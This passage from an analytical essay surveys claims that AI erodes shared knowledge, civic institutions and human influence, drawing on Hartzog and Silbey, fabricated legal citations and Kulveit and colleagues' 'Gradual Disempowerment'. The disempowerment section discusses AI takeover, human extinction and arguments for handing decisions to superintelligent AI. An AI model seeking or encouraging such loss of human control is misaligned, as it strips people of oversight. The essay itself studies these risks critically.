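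Robbins proposes paid positions for senior practitioners, who would audit AI output and use the errors they find to improve standards. Unlike garbling, this would not require making AI worse.

The model also leaves out what people do with the effort they save. A doctor who spends less time on routine diagnoses might study unusual cases and publish more about them. Kallel and El Louadi argue that if people systematically redirected their effort this way, the mechanism would fail. The early rise in novel questions on Stack Overflow is consistent with their argument, but it did not last.

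### Knowledge that AI produces

The basic model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, but by late 2026 this was false in mathematics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* reports that in October its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, followed the next day. In December, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, another OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

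Acemoglu and colleagues had allowed for this possibility in an extension on what they call synthetic data. AI adds an amount s to general knowledge each period, whether or not anyone makes an effort:

1/X_next = 1/(X + λ_G·I·e + s) + Σ².

Total collapse can no longer happen, because some knowledge arrives even if everyone stops learning. For any given s, more accurate personal advice still discourages effort and leaves a smaller stock of knowledge. But the extension holds s fixed while advice improves, and the same technical progress could raise s too. In the illustration, if AI adds s each round, the trap disappears once s exceeds a fifth of A, or 0.08 when A is 0.4. Whether better AI destroys shared knowledge then depends on which improves faster, its ability to add to that knowledge or its ability to give personal advice.

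How much AI adds to knowledge probably differs between fields. Acemoglu and colleagues name formal proof checking as an area where AI can create new knowledge, because a computer can check the result. It takes much longer to find out whether a drug prolongs life or a pension strategy works over 30 years. AI can suggest drugs and strategies much faster than people can, but the evidence still has to come from patients and markets. The assumption that AI adds little is therefore more reasonable for medicine and investing, the paper's own examples, than for mathematics.

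A capable AI system could also make it less realistic to assume that personal advice is useless to someone without general knowledge. A patient can benefit from the right pill without knowing any pharmacology. If an AI system understands both the disease and the patient, the doctor's ignorance may matter only when the system makes a mistake.

The model's treatment of such mistakes is too optimistic because it assumes people know exactly how accurate the AI is and never trust it too much. Real users have to judge its accuracy themselves, which requires some of the general knowledge that the AI gives them less reason to acquire.

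## The claim that AI destroys civic institutions

Robbins's objection to the knowledge collapse model relies on people who teach and check for a living, many of whom work for universities, courts and newspapers. In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025), two law professors at Boston University argue that AI will ruin these institutions too. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". The essay circulated as a draft from December 2025 and appeared in the UC Law Journal in 2026.

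### Institutions and organisations

Hartzog and Silbey follow sociologists in using "institution" to mean the "commonly circulating norms and values covering a recognizable field of human action". Law, journalism and higher education are institutions in this sense. A particular court, newspaper or university is an organisation, even though people call a university an institution in everyday speech. An organisation has staff, a budget and formal roles, and it puts the institution's norms into practice. A newspaper's fact-checking desk, for example, applies journalism's commitment to telling the truth.

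AI could make an organisation more productive while weakening it as an institution. A court that cleared its backlog with AI would produce more judgments, but the people who lost might no longer accept those judgments as fair. Hartzog and Silbey argue that an institution lasts only while people inside and outside it believe in its purpose and competence. People form that belief by dealing with one another repeatedly, which is also how they pass on the institution's rules and slowly change them.

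### How AI could damage a university

Hartzog and Silbey describe the damage in terms of affordances, the uses that an object's design encourages. A mug's design, for example, encourages people to lift it to their mouths. They argue that AI encourages people to hand over tasks, defer to the output and do without each other. They apply this argument in most detail to universities.

The damage to expertise occurs even when the AI is accurate, because students and staff get less practice and the university loses know-how they would have passed on to their successors. When the AI is wrong, somebody has to find and fix the mistake, or it spreads. Hartzog and Silbey also expect AI to produce average work that crowds out the unusual ideas research depends on.

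Hartzog and Silbey also argue that AI lets institutions skip the debate behind their decisions. Academics decide what counts as knowledge by arguing, for example as peer reviewers or on tenure committees. Suppose a committee asks AI to rank the applicants for a job. The ranking may be sensible, but it contains judgments about what makes research good that the committee has never discussed. A member who would have spoken up for an unusual candidate would now have to argue against the ranking. Hartzog and Silbey add that AI cannot show moral courage because it has nothing to lose. They contrast it with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm.

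Finally, Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI isolates people. A student who asks a chatbot for help has less reason to get to know the teacher, and a teacher who prepares classes with ChatGPT may lose the students' trust. In a survey they cite, half of students said using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teachers. The survey was about schools, though, and feeling less connected to a teacher is a milder effect than the loss of public trust they predict.

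The evidence for these steps is uneven. Experiments such as those in Turkey support the claim about learners' skills, and Zhao's trial gives some support to the claim about isolation, though the effect was small. The claim about decisions rests mainly on reasoning and examples.

Hartzog and Silbey make similar arguments about other institutions:

- **Courts:** They imagine a demand for $100,000 in back taxes that no official can explain, and a judge who lengthens a sentence on the advice of an AI system. People cannot contest reasons that nobody gives them.
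- **The press:** Cheap AI text buries accurate reporting (and publishers are losing visitors to AI search summaries). AI also cannot decide to risk angering powerful people.
- **Civic life:** They draw on *Bowling Alone*, in which the political scientist Robert Putnam described Americans' withdrawal from community life. People do favours for strangers partly because they expect others to do the same, and time spent with a chatbot does nothing to build that expectation. This worry is separate from the fear that states will neglect citizens whose labour they no longer need.

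### Is the design at fault, or careless use?

Hartzog and Silbey make a strong claim and a weaker one without separating them. The strong claim is that AI harms institutions when people use it as its designers intended, "even in its most optimal deployments". Hendrix (2026) summarises their position the same way in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*. The weaker claim is in the conclusion of their draft, which warns of what happens when organisations embrace AI fully and use it "indiscreetly". That leaves open whether careful use is safe.

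Most of their examples support only the weaker claim. An AI system at the US Food and Drug Administration reportedly invented studies, and an Alaskan school policy on phones cited research that did not exist. A person could have prevented the harm, at least in the school's case, by looking up the references. The Department of Government Efficiency, which the Trump administration set up to cut spending, used AI to monitor federal employees and to combine data that the government had deliberately kept apart. Officials chose those aims, although AI may have made them easier to achieve.

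Some of the examples are not about generative AI. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the essay but wants "Generative" added to its title, because he thinks its criticisms apply to current approaches rather than to every possible kind of AI. But Hartzog and Silbey define AI more broadly, to include facial recognition and automated decision software. Their worry about unexplained criminal sentences fits the risk-scoring programs that some American courts used before ChatGPT.

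The experiments on learning also count against the strong claim. The Turkish students did worse on the exam after using the ordinary chatbot but not after using the one that gave hints, so the harm depended on the chatbot's design, which a school could change.

Hartzog and Silbey reasonably reply that people take shortcuts, employers want to save money, and nobody should expect millions of users to resist temptation indefinitely. Most of the Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot did ask it for answers, so careless use may be the predictable result of products that make it easy. The evidence supports this explanation much better than it supports the claim that careful use is also destructive.

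Their premise that AI can only look backwards and rarely produces original ideas now looks weaker, because OpenAI's models have since settled major open problems in mathematics. This makes it less likely that AI necessarily stalls research. It doesn't affect their argument that a judge owes a defendant reasons.

Their remedies are also milder than their diagnosis. They recommend electoral reform, local action and bans on particular practices, such as facial-recognition surveillance, but do not propose banning AI from universities or courts. They discussed this mismatch, and the case for AI tools built for a particular institution, on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026). If such tools would do less damage than a general chatbot, the harm depends on which AI an institution adopts and how.

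### Compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a response in January 2026. He objects in the abstract, which Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reproduces, that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI with. They seem to have in mind ideal institutions, such as transparent courts and universities devoted to free inquiry. Real institutions often fall short of that ideal, and AI might fix some of their failures.

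The objection is most persuasive when applied to people who have no lawyer. Millions cannot afford legal help, according to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. In the United States, the government must provide a lawyer for a poor person facing prison on a criminal charge, but usually not for one facing eviction. The federal judge Stephanos Bibas writes in *Lawyers' Monopoly and the Promise of AI* that American lawyers have tried for decades to fill this gap with free help, without success. Many tenants would probably get no legal advice if they didn't use a chatbot, even if the chatbot's advice is imperfect.

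Consider 100 tenants who each have a valid defence against eviction, of whom 20 have lawyers. Suppose the chance of presenting that defence properly is 80% with a lawyer, 50% with AI and 20% alone. These figures are invented. Without AI, 32 tenants present their defence properly. If the other 80 all use AI, and ten of those with lawyers drop them to save money, the number rises to 53. In general, AI helps tenants overall if

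u × (A − N) > s × (L − A),

where u is the number who would otherwise have no help, s is the number who give up a lawyer, and L, A and N are the chances with a lawyer, with AI and with no help. Because u is so much larger than s here, AI would do more good than harm as long as A was above about 27%.

However, A could be lower than N. A tenant might rely on a case that a chatbot made up, when telling the judge about the broken heating would have worked. Landlords can use AI too, and Curl points out in *YLS AI policy and the legal system* that the value of legal services in a dispute is relative, so help that both sides receive may partly cancel out. He also lists rules that could keep AI from making legal help more accessible, such as those that allow only licensed lawyers to practise.

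The calculation also leaves out the court, which has to read whatever the tenants file. Arbel (2025), a law professor at the University of Alabama, argues that courts should use AI to increase their own capacity instead of fighting its use by litigants. Hartzog and Silbey would probably see this as a further loss of human judgment. Much would depend on whether a court used AI to sort documents or to decide eviction cases.

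Perlman's question is less useful for judging long-run effects. A chatbot could help today's tenants while leaving fewer young lawyers with simple cases to learn from, and a comparison of this year's outcomes would miss that. The legal scholar Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for the online journal Jotwell, reads Perlman as asking for an ordinary weighing of harms and benefits. He suggests that Hartzog and Silbey are closer to a precautionary approach, which makes sense if the damage would be catastrophic and irreversible. But precaution also has drawbacks, and many of them would fall on people without lawyers.

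Horwitz also objects that public trust in institutions had been falling for years before ChatGPT. His example is the New York Times in 2020, when reporters objected to the work of the separate opinion section and the section's editor lost his job. Horwitz thinks AI may be speeding up a decline that had already begun. If so, a further fall in trust would not by itself show that AI was responsible.

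### Invented cases in court

Fabricated citations are the best-documented damage that generative AI has done to courts. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers $5,000 over a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that relied on cases ChatGPT had made up. Since April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has kept *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of decisions from around the world in which a court dealt with such material. It had 2,334 entries by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

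The number of cases has been falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He mainly credits better AI models, but some of the decline may come from delays in finding cases. The quarterly figures imply that the database now includes 944 decisions from before 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported only about 712 at the end of December 2025. More than 200 older decisions must have been added since, so the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

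Charlotin himself concludes that invented citations are not a major problem. American courts alone receive tens of millions of cases a year. But his database includes only decisions in which a court discussed invented citations, and nobody knows how many others went unnoticed.

Most entries involve people representing themselves. Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 885 such entries among 1,492 American ones in October 2026, and 587 involving lawyers. Perlman hopes AI will help some of the people who represent themselves. The count includes those who got into trouble, but not those who filed a sound argument they could not have written alone. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and the internet, analysed 114 cases involving lawyers and found that the great majority of the lawyers worked alone or in small firms.

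Courts still hold people responsible for what they file. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months, and said it might have been more lenient if they had admitted using AI and apologised. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. This is the kind of adaptation that Hartzog and Silbey think AI prevents. It also burdens judges, who complain that fake cases distract them from the merits of real ones.

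As invented cases become rarer, the remaining errors may be harder to catch. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. Searching for the case name would reveal none of these mistakes. A citator, a tool that tracks whether later courts have overturned a decision, can catch the last kind. But noticing a needless concession or a dropped argument requires a lawyer who knows the case, so the shift toward these errors makes the worry about lost expertise more serious.

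Universities seem to be handling the same problem less well. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million research papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were to works that do not exist. Journals and the websites that host unpublished papers caught only a fraction of them. One likely reason is that a lawyer can win by exposing an opponent's fake case, while a peer reviewer is usually unpaid and gains little from looking up every reference. The damage seems to depend on an institution's own checks as well as on AI, which is hard to reconcile with the strong claim.

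### AI as a mediator

Hartzog and Silbey also argue that handing deliberation to AI makes a society less able to settle its disagreements. The best-known experiment on this, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), had more encouraging results. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, asked small groups of people in Britain for their opinions on divisive political questions. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might endorse, then revised them in response to participants' criticisms. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

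A preference of 56% is modest, but it shows that AI can take part in deliberation without making people more divided. The experiment is weaker evidence about isolation, because participants sent their views to the model instead of talking to each other. Members of a real committee get to know their opponents, which may help them with the next dispute. Agreeing on a statement is also easier when nobody has to pay for a new road or live next to it.

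People may also be reluctant to let AI run such discussions. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch described different kinds of public discussion to a sample of Germans. Respondents were less willing to join a discussion facilitated by AI and expected its quality to be lower. They were judging a description, so experience might change their minds. But people with a favourable view of AI were less put off, so a citizens' assembly run by AI might attract an unrepresentative group, even if the AI summarised their views fairly.

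## Gradual disempowerment of humanity by useful AI

Hartzog and Silbey fear for particular institutions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue more broadly that humanity could lose influence over its whole economy, culture and system of government because AI does useful things better or more cheaply than people. They argue that this could happen without deliberate misuse or a sudden takeover by power-seeking AI, the scenarios described in most earlier work on AI catastrophes. Companies, governments and individuals could each have good reasons to rely on AI, and people could still end up unable to direct the result. Unlike the situational disempowerment that Sharma and colleagues studied, this loss would affect everyone and might be permanent.

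Condensed, the argument has five premises:

1. Economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people's labour, attention and consent.
2. AI will become able to do nearly everything that people do for these systems, and competition will push organisations to use it.
3. A system that no longer needs people has less reason to serve them, and people have weaker means of correcting it.
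4. Lost influence over one system speeds up losses in the others.
5. The loss could become permanent and end in human extinction.

The conclusion can be doubtful even if each premise is likely. If each of the five premises is 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Less extreme conclusions need fewer premises. For example, most people could lose most of their influence without humanity going extinct.

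### Why societies have served people

People openly steer economies and states by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people have a less visible but more important influence because economies, states and cultures have depended on them. Employers have to pay workers, who then have money to spend as customers. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at about 60% of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave rulers a reason to educate people and grant them rights. Even a dictator needs police, who might refuse an order. Customs and beliefs have survived only when people passed them on, so the ones that ruined their followers tended to die out.

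The best evidence for the premise comes from rentier states, whose governments get most of their revenue from sources such as oil. These governments depend less on taxpayers, and their citizens tend to have less say in politics. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens and needs their work.

Pensioners are a harder case for the theory that people lose influence once the economy doesn't need their work. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But they also live among workers who love them and expect to grow old themselves. No society has ever managed without most people's work, so there is no historical evidence of how well votes and affection would protect people if their work were no longer needed.

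### When AI could replace people

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work the machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could compete with people at almost all mental work, including any new jobs that appear. A company can copy an AI system in minutes, run it day and night and avoid many of the taxes and rules that apply to employees. A company that insisted on human review of every decision might lose customers to a faster rival. Young people may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make employers rely on AI sooner.

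Wages could be a misleading guide to how far this has gone. In a simplified model from the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising pay over the next few years would not refute the premise.

Forecasts of when AI will outperform people at most work differ by decades. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil, in a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month, gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster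 (someone with an excellent forecasting record) said 2047.

The institute polled its panel in April and May 2026, before AI settled several famous problems in mathematics, so some members might now give earlier dates. Governments would have a generation to prepare if the date were around 2050, but little time if it were early.

People may also keep some jobs that AI could do. Laws may require a human doctor or judge, and many people will go on paying for human nurses, priests and footballers. Some human work would probably survive, but the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues requires only a large fall in the share of income that people earn by working.

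### Less influence over the economy

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people decide how to spend 90 of them. Output then grows to 1,000 units, but people direct only 180. They are twice as rich as before but direct 18% of the economy instead of 90%. This is relative disempowerment, and many people might not mind it. But the supply of land has not grown tenfold, so whoever directs the other 82% can outbid them for it. Absolute disempowerment begins when people struggle to afford food and housing in a rich economy.

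Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, asks in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* who would direct that other 82%. Shares, land and data centres belong to people, so if human wages disappeared, income would go to human owners, who could have AI invest it for them. Because AI systems are so easy to copy, competition would push any wages they earned down towards the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson expects extreme inequality, with a small fraction of people owning most of the capital, but he doesn't expect the economy to escape human control.

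Kulveit answered in the comments that property rights depend on a state to enforce them, so people's incomes would depend on the state more than they do now. He also argued that owners may have little say over income that others collect in their name. For example, the British tax authority collects revenue for His Majesty, but the King no longer decides how to spend it, as kings once did. Another reader objected that kings did not lose this power peacefully. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed first, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one.

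A co-author argued that a worker whose savings are stolen can earn more, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. The co-author also noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic. That example is out of date because Anthropic went public in November 2026, although ordinary investors missed its earlier growth.

Davidson's objection points to a real gap in the paper, which says little about how AI systems would come to own or control so much. But the objection is less reassuring for people who own nothing, because they would depend on the goodwill of owners and governments even if humans still owned every share in every company.

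### AI-made culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to include beliefs, customs, values, art and media. They compare its development to evolution. Some ideas spread because they help the people who adopt them, as recipes and money do. Others spread by exploiting human weaknesses, but until now even these have needed living people to carry them. If AI systems write, select and pass on most material, an idea could spread while doing great harm to its human audience.

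Kulveit and colleagues see Sydney as an early example of a cultural pattern that survived partly because machines reproduce it so easily. Sydney was a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, so it entered the text that developers use to train later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies, though the harm was small.

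Societies took years to learn how to deal with spam and social media addiction. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI could test new messages on people much faster, and find appealing but harmful ones before anyone has learned to resist them. People might still produce more art than ever, but the researchers compare this future to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have gained new tools and wider audiences but have little influence over the states around them.

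On Deezer and Google, however, AI-made material gained attention more through its placement than its volume. Who controls the recommendations may therefore matter more than who makes the material, and at present people at a few companies control those recommendations.

Davidson added that people would still choose what to consume as long as they had money. He argued that those who fell for harmful material would visibly do badly, and that others would copy people who were doing well. Kulveit replied that this treats preferences as fixed, although culture largely creates them. He said that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence American political debate, and even Elon Musk's opinions, though their owners have little money. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that make culture. A co-author was not reassured, because people already run businesses that produce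 clickbait, and AI would let them produce it more effectively.

### A state that lives on taxes from AI profits

The premise that losses spread between systems is easiest to illustrate with a state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies. In an invented example, taxes on what people earn and spend at first provide 80% of the state's revenue. Decades later, AI does most of the work and these taxes provide 10%. Taxes on AI companies' profits provide the other 90%, and the government pays every citizen an income.

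If a group provides a share s of revenue and can withhold a fraction f of it, its threat is worth

s × f.

If taxes on what people earn and spend fell from 80% of a state's revenue to 10%, and profit taxes made up the rest, a general strike that halved earnings and spending would cost the state 5% of its revenue instead of 40%. An AI company that paid a third of the profit taxes could cost the state 30% by moving abroad. Ministers would therefore have good reason to listen to that company. They would also have less reason to fund schools, because educated citizens would no longer bring in much extra tax.

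The government then allows AI companies to replace more workers, because the companies' profits pay for everyone's income. The companies spend some of their money on lobbying, advertising and media that present reliance on AI as progress. As more voters accept that view, fewer object when AI replaces officials and police officers, some of whom might have refused an unjust order. Redistribution has replaced lost wages, but it has made everyone dependent on the state. Kulveit and colleagues stress that citizens lose economic leverage over the state just as the state gains it over them.

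But the citizens in this example can still vote. A party that proposed cutting an income on which most voters depended would probably lose, just as parties that threaten pensions do. For citizens to lose their influence, something would have to weaken elections too. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI may write laws too complex for voters or even politicians to follow, and that AI surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grow. This is easy to imagine in a dictatorship, but in a working democracy it would require voters to lose interest or a government to break the rules while people could still punish it.

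Davidson also asks why the three systems, which now serve people fairly well, would not help each other keep doing so. Voters could tax companies, for example, and a public that valued independence could punish politicians who gave it away. A co-author replied that the influence can run in either direction, and that the greatest danger is a culture in which people believe they should hand AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible. The paper shows that losses could spread between systems, but does not estimate whether the pressures that spread them would be stronger than those that stop them.

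### Adaptation and resistance

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, gives the most detailed version of that criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* The paper argues that theories of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse. These theories describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back.

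Jedlička names several social mechanisms that could change the course of gradual disempowerment. People who feel that something is taking away their freedom often try to get it back, a response psychologists call reactance. Workers who lose their jobs to AI could form a movement against it, while those whose incomes depend on AI could form a rival one. Many of the people at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers were. Countries also differ. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's Communist Party has tighter control over companies. Jedlička therefore expects several futures instead of one global decline.

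Fear of advanced AI could change its development before it arrives. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a sudden break in social life caused by people's expectations of advanced AI. Predictions of disempowerment might therefore help prevent it.

Kulveit and colleagues briefly discuss resistance. They think regulation can slow the process, but that companies and countries that hold back may lose out to those that do not. If so, differences between countries would offer less protection than Jedlička hopes, because the most powerful states might be the ones whose citizens had given up the most control.

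The timing of resistance also matters. American screenwriters, whose 2023 strike Jedlička mentions, could demand rules on AI because the studios still needed scripts, but a strike has little force when nobody needs the strikers' work. Past resistance is therefore good evidence that people will object early on, but weaker evidence that they could reverse the process late. Jedlička does not predict which mechanisms will prevail, and accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, or that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

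### Why AI that obeys its owner may not be enough

Much AI safety research aims at alignment, which here means making an AI system do what its owner or developer wants. Kulveit and colleagues think this would not prevent gradual disempowerment. A shipping company's aligned AI might advise it to replace its human managers, and a rival's AI might give the same advice. Each owner would get what they asked for, but together they would create an economy in which human managers have no influence.

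Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of the theory either involve misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in charge. If alignment works, presidents and heads of AI companies will have truthful advisers warning them that they are about to lose power. Only a few dozen people might need to agree to prevent that loss. Davidson guesses a future in which everybody loses power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

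In reply, Kulveit argued that powerful people often serve their institutions more than they control them. If a government's AI is loyal to the state, its leaders may end up approving whatever it recommends, but if it is loyal to the president personally, the country is moving toward dictatorship. A co-author suggested that leaders might also knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a century of wealth and power followed by an AI takeover. The disagreement matters less for everyone outside this small group, because they lose their influence in either case.

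One proposal is to give every person a loyal AI representative. Kulveit (2025) argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that this would help but not enough, because companies and governments would have representatives too. At present, people do a company's thinking, so a clever customer can sometimes outwit it. A customer with a cheap AI model would probably lose to a company that could afford the best model and run it for longer. A company's AI systems could also share information and work towards one aim, whereas the representatives of a million citizens would have to reconcile all their different wishes.

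That last point may be too pessimistic. Suppose a bank overcharges 10,000 customers by £20 each. None of them will spend a week on a complaint about £20, so the bank keeps £200,000. Their AI representatives could find each other and prepare a joint claim at almost no cost. The bank already had lawyers, so cheap representation helps the customers more than the bank. Such coordination works best when people want the same thing, as these customers do, and much less well when they disagree, for example about taxes or immigration.

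Kulveit acknowledges that nobody has a good theory of how bargaining between stronger and weaker AI systems would turn out. His research group began experiments on it but cut them back almost to nothing for lack of money. His best guess is that people will also need a state committed to preserving their power, though his theory implies that such a state would weaken.

### From lost influence to extinction

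Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could go extinct by losing the resources it needs to survive, such as farmland, clean water, energy and supply chains that deliver food and medicine. If AI-run businesses could use the same land and energy more profitably, markets would tend to move those resources away from people. By then people would lack the money to outbid the businesses and the political power to stop them. They could die out even if no AI system aimed to kill them. The paper quotes the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would cede control in a way that leads to its extinction.

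The argument is weakest where it infers permanent disempowerment or extinction from people handing tasks to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that extinction needs a separate case, because people live in many different places and some could adapt even to a global disaster. Even permanent disempowerment does not follow from handing tasks to AI, since people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the AI and institutions that can change the arrangement. A convincing argument has to explain why each of these would fail.

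Keeping people alive might also be cheap. If the economy became 1,000 times as large, everyone could keep today's standard of living for 0.1% of its output, though someone would still have to want to pay. A co-author argued that a future government or billionaire might prefer to spend the resources on something else, such as digital minds they considered superior to people. That could happen, but it involves a deliberate choice to let people die, which is very different from everyone following ordinary incentives.

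The theory is important even if humanity does not go extinct. Researchers in this field also count the permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future as an existential catastrophe, however comfortably people live.

### Measures and remedies

Kulveit and colleagues first propose measuring the problem by tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, how many major company decisions AI makes, and how much of the most popular material was created by people. For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of laws and the role of AI in courts and security forces. Some of these measures would be hard to interpret. Laws can grow longer for reasons unrelated to AI, and a manager who signs off on an AI recommendation may or may not have made the decision. But sceptics could also use a steady record of these measures to show that the theory is failing.

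Governments could limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of property and taxing AI revenue. They could also strengthen people's influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates for individuals and rules that keep laws and AI outputs understandable. Kulveit and colleagues regard the limits mostly as stopgaps, because each one sacrifices some benefit of AI, which gives companies and countries a reason to avoid it. They say no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and call for research on how to keep a whole civilisation of people and AI systems responsive to human interests.

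One remedy, taxing AI revenue and distributing the proceeds, conflicts with the paper's own warning, because this is how the state in the example above became dependent on AI companies. Davidson suggests giving everyone capital instead of a yearly payment. The state would use AI taxes to fund an investment account for each citizen, who could withdraw only the returns. Citizens' income would then not depend on a new political decision every year, though it would still depend on the state respecting their property.

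Davidson also thinks most of this work can wait, because a gradual problem will be easier to understand once it has begun, and better AI will be available to help. Waiting is sensible if people keep the power to act on what they learn. But Kulveit and colleagues fear that the process will weaken elections, strikes and public debate, the usual ways societies correct their mistakes. This is a reason to protect them early, even for someone who doubts the rest of the theory.

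### Handing decisions to superintelligent AI

Some critics reject the assumption that losing influence to AI would be bad. Davidson argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit on an online forum, compared humanity to the aristocracy, which lost relative power in the industrial revolution, an outcome most people do not regard as bad. The comparison is less reassuring from the aristocrats' point of view, however, and it puts all of humanity in their position.

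*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, so people could remain in control of what they care about without directly controlling AI. A train passenger, for example, chooses the destination without driving the train. On this view, handing over tasks is safe as long as people can change their goals and the system responds.

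In November 2026, AI companies began to dispute this question publicly. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Meta's Alexandr Wang warned against a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned against a loss of "agency and control".

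*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), published in Newsweek, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the view that an Axios report seemed to attribute to him. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He did not address his earlier remarks about turning life-critical decisions over to AI, which Axios had cited, and Axios stood by its report. He also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, according to Mills. These executives run competing companies and can say that humans should stay in charge without giving anything up, so their statements are weak evidence of what any of them will build.

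Amodei opposed letting AI govern, but thought it clearly desirable in many cases for AI to do particular tasks, such as driving cars, designing cancer drugs or writing software from start to finish, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). He added that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to limit job losses.

The line between using AI for tasks and letting it govern may not hold by itself, because governing consists largely of tasks. A minister may ask AI to summarise a consultation, then to draft the bill, and later to advise on how courts should interpret it. Each request is reasonable, and the minister still signs the bill. But if nobody in the ministry can any longer judge whether the advice is good, AI has gradually taken over much of the governing, although no one decided that it should.

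## What earlier alarms about technology got right and wrong

Sceptics often answer these arguments with history. People once feared that novels, radio, television and video games would ruin minds or break up communities, and most of those fears faded. Most of the alarms were probably wrong, so anyone who thinks generative AI is different needs to say why.

The list of past panics is biased, though, because people stop calling an alarm a panic once it proves right. Doctors who warned about leaded petrol were correct, so nobody now lists their warnings as a panic alongside the fear of novels.

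### Why technology panics recur

Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, explains why panics about technology recur in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). She cites Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who reported in 1941 that more than half the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films.

Orben describes a four-stage cycle. A new technology becomes popular, and adults blame it for changes they dislike in the young. Politicians take up the worry but leave scientists to find out what is wrong. The scientists start almost from scratch and repeat old arguments about how to measure use and whether it causes the harm. Before they reach a firm answer, a newer technology arrives and attention moves to that.

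This account supports the argument from history but also weakens it. If people stopped worrying about radio because television had arrived, that does not show that radio was harmless. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Orben and J. Nathan Matias argued that research on digital harms is too slow to protect people, and that governments may sometimes need to act on less evidence than scientists would like.

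### The internet paradox

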